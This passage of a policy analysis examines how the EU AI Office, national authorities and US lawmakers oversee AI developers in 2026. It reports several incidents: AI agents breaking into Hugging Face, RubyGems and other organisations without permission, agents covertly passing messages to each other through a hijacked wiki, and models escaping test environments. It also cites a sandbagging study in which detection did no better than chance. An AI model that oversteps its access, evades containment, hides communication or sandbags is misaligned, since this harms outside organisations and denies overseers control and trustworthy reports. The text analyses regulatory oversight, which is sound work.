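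Outside experts can fill some of the gap. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Commission, and the Office can appoint experts for particular evaluations. But permanent staff still have to choose the experts, judge their work and defend decisions based on it. Changing the pay and nationality rules for a few technical posts would probably help more than adding the same amount of money to the general budget.

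### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed them that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission announced them publicly on 1 September as a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), so some reports give that as the date they were sent. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

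The Commission's safety questions covered how developers protect models from theft by people or AI, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers.

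If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one, and can fine the company only if it doesn't answer that one either. This takes time but needs no new technology. An official doesn't need a special tool to see whether a company has published a summary. Checking a claim that nobody could steal a model is much harder, and the answers to the safety questions will be useful only if the Office can test some of them.

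The Commission at first focused on companies it had no regular contact with. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that in September it would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations without permission. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Euronews report.

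The Commission has apparently not yet fined a provider or carried out a formal evaluation under Article 92, but by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Access was therefore not the main obstacle at this stage, at least for finished models that developers were willing to share.

A formal evaluation would require more from the available methods. In the UK institute's sandbagging experiment, even a team that could retrain the models did no better than guessing. If the AI Office evaluated whether a leading model tends to escape from its test environment, it could face a similar problem, and the company's lawyers could challenge the result.

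### Who can report a problem

The AI Office has also opened three channels through which outsiders can send it information. The first is a complaint tool that anyone can use. The second is for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its provider has broken the rules on documentation, copyright or security. The third lets people who work with AI providers report breaches in confidence.

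Reports from engineers and from companies that build on a model are more promising than New York's reliance on job applicants, because both groups know things that the public can't see. An engineer may know that a safety test never took place, and a company may notice that the model's documentation is wrong. But the company may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on, and the Office needs staff to follow up the reports it gets.

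### Models that are not yet on the market

Several of the summer's incidents happened while developers were testing their models. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin say this means the Act doesn't apply to testing. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as a real-world test.

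The Commission takes a broader view. It told Joana Soares, a reporter for Tech Policy Press, that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk begin with a model's main training run and last until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus and described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market.

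The Commission's reading makes sense for the duty to assess risks, because a provider can hardly wait until after release to assess a model. It is less convincing for the strongest remedies, because restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does little if nobody can buy it yet. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab points out that a provider can also say it has shut down the model concerned and now uses another. He suggests that regulators specify what else they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

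Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, thinks the Office has sufficient powers but lacks resources, expertise and political backing. More money could provide the resources and expertise, but settling what the exemption covers needs a court ruling or an amendment. Until then, a provider under investigation has good reason to argue that the incident happened during research.

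### Four months without a report

In May 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents got into RubyGems, a site from which programmers download packages for the language Ruby. The site stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May, and its operators deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its role only in September, around when researchers published an account of the attack. It said the agents had only been trying to get internet access for harmless tasks. Similar agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

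Article 55 of the AI Act requires OpenAI to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report about RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

A prompt report would have given the AI Office about two months before the Hugging Face break-in to ask how OpenAI kept its agents contained. The Office could not have forced an answer, because its powers began only in August, but it could have requested one, warned similar sites and noticed the similarity between the two incidents. Four months later, it had to rely on whatever logs the company had kept. The people who run RubyGems also had to clean up without a public explanation of where the files came from.

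An early report might not have prevented the July break-in, and OpenAI may not have known what its agents had done in May. Euractiv describes the May incident as recently discovered, and OpenAI said in September that it was still investigating how its agents behaved during training. If the company didn't know, a stricter reporting deadline would not have helped. OpenAI would have needed better monitoring of its agents, a technical problem that research can help solve.

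The Act is also vague about which incidents companies must report. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A four-day freeze on registrations may not qualify, even if the behaviour behind it would worry a regulator. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the duty may not extend to future incidents.

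OpenAI did file a report on another case, in which its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki and used the site to pass messages to each other. The Commission would not say when it received the report (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki case did not clearly fall into either category (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for this kind of unintended behaviour (Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026).

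The Commission could remove much of the doubt by listing behaviours that providers must always report, such as any unauthorised access to someone else's computers, whatever the damage. The list would be easy to write, but it would bring in many reports of trivial cases, so the Office would need a common format and people to sort them.

Investigators may also find it hard to establish who knew what, and when. The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that the AI Act doesn't directly empower the Commission to interview people or inspect premises when it supervises model providers, powers it has under the Digital Services Act. Forkast lists inspections among the tools available since August 2026, but these may apply only to finished AI systems, for which the Commission can act as a market surveillance authority. For an incident during training, the AI Office may have to rely on written answers.

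### Why the standards were late

Regulators have had little chance to enforce the rules for hiring software and other high-risk systems, because the EU postponed them to December 2027. The postponement took effect only six days before the rules were due to apply, and late harmonised standards were one reason for it.

The Commission had asked the standardisation organisations CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with an original deadline of the end of April 2025. The drafters started work while politicians were still changing the Act. The process is slow because standards committees look for consensus among national delegations, and because many of their experts work for companies that the standards will affect.

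The subject also makes these standards hard to write. A standard for lifts can specify how much weight a cable must hold, but a standard for hiring software has to deal with discrimination, and two reasonable measures of that can give opposite results for the same product. Engineers on a committee can explain the conflict, but they have no special authority to decide which kind of fairness the law should prefer. Extra funding for the experts' time would speed up the drafting but not that decision.

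### For and against the delay

Some delay was sensible by the summer of 2026. Without standards, providers would have had to choose their own measures and thresholds in August, with no reliable way to tell whether an authority would accept them. Large companies could have paid lawyers to write a defensible file. Small ones would have found that harder, and might have had to redo their work once the standards appeared. Authorities would have had weak cases, and losing the first few in court could have discouraged them from bringing more.

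The delay also does harm beyond leaving products unchecked for sixteen months. The rules exempt most software already on sale when they begin to apply, so a longer delay exempts more products. It also rewards companies whose objections to drafts contributed to the delay, whether or not they meant to cause it. Once a legislature has moved a deadline because the standards weren't ready, committee members can reasonably expect it to do so again.

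The Commission's original proposal in November 2025 tied the start of the duties to its own finding that standards and other support were available, with the present dates as the latest possible start. Fixed dates give companies more certainty and prevent slow work on standards from delaying the law, but they don't make the standards committee finish. New York's experience is a warning, because the city postponed Local Law 144 twice while it wrote the rules, and the final version still left employers largely to decide whether the law covered them.

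The EU could have postponed the duties while keeping pressure on companies to finish the standards. The Commission can issue common specifications if the standards aren't ready, and the Omnibus could have required it to publish drafts by a set date, such as a year before the duties apply. Companies that disliked the drafts would then have had a reason to finish the standards first. The Commission can still set a date and publish drafts without new legislation.

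### National authorities

National authorities, which will check most high-risk systems, also needed the extra time. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao Ya (高, 2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

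Naming a contact point is only an administrative step. Some of the eight states may have had nobody who could test hiring software, and some of the other 19 may already have had capable inspectors. No comparable public figure exists for the number of inspectors or their technical skills. Still, missing the deadline for such a basic step by seven months suggests that many governments were not treating the work as urgent.

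The New York Comptroller's method would be a good way to measure readiness before December 2027. Each authority could check the same 30 or so hiring products, and a separate expert team could then recheck them. Comparing the results would show which authorities miss problems and which duties they interpret differently. This would cost little compared with a research programme, and could show whether inspectors need better tools or just clearer instructions.

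### Proposals in the United States

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Fortune (2026). On 24 September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A year-long violation could bring fines of $91 million, about 3% of a $3 billion annual turnover. The AI Act's maximum is higher for larger companies, although the bill's fines could add up over several violations.

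Other proposals in Congress would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Resident evaluators could solve two problems that the AI Office has faced. They could see an escape happen without waiting for the company's report, and they could watch a model during training, before it goes on the market. They would still need methods for recognising a dangerous model. After years in a company's offices, they may also grow reluctant to criticise it. The government would have to compete with AI companies to recruit them from a small group of specialists.
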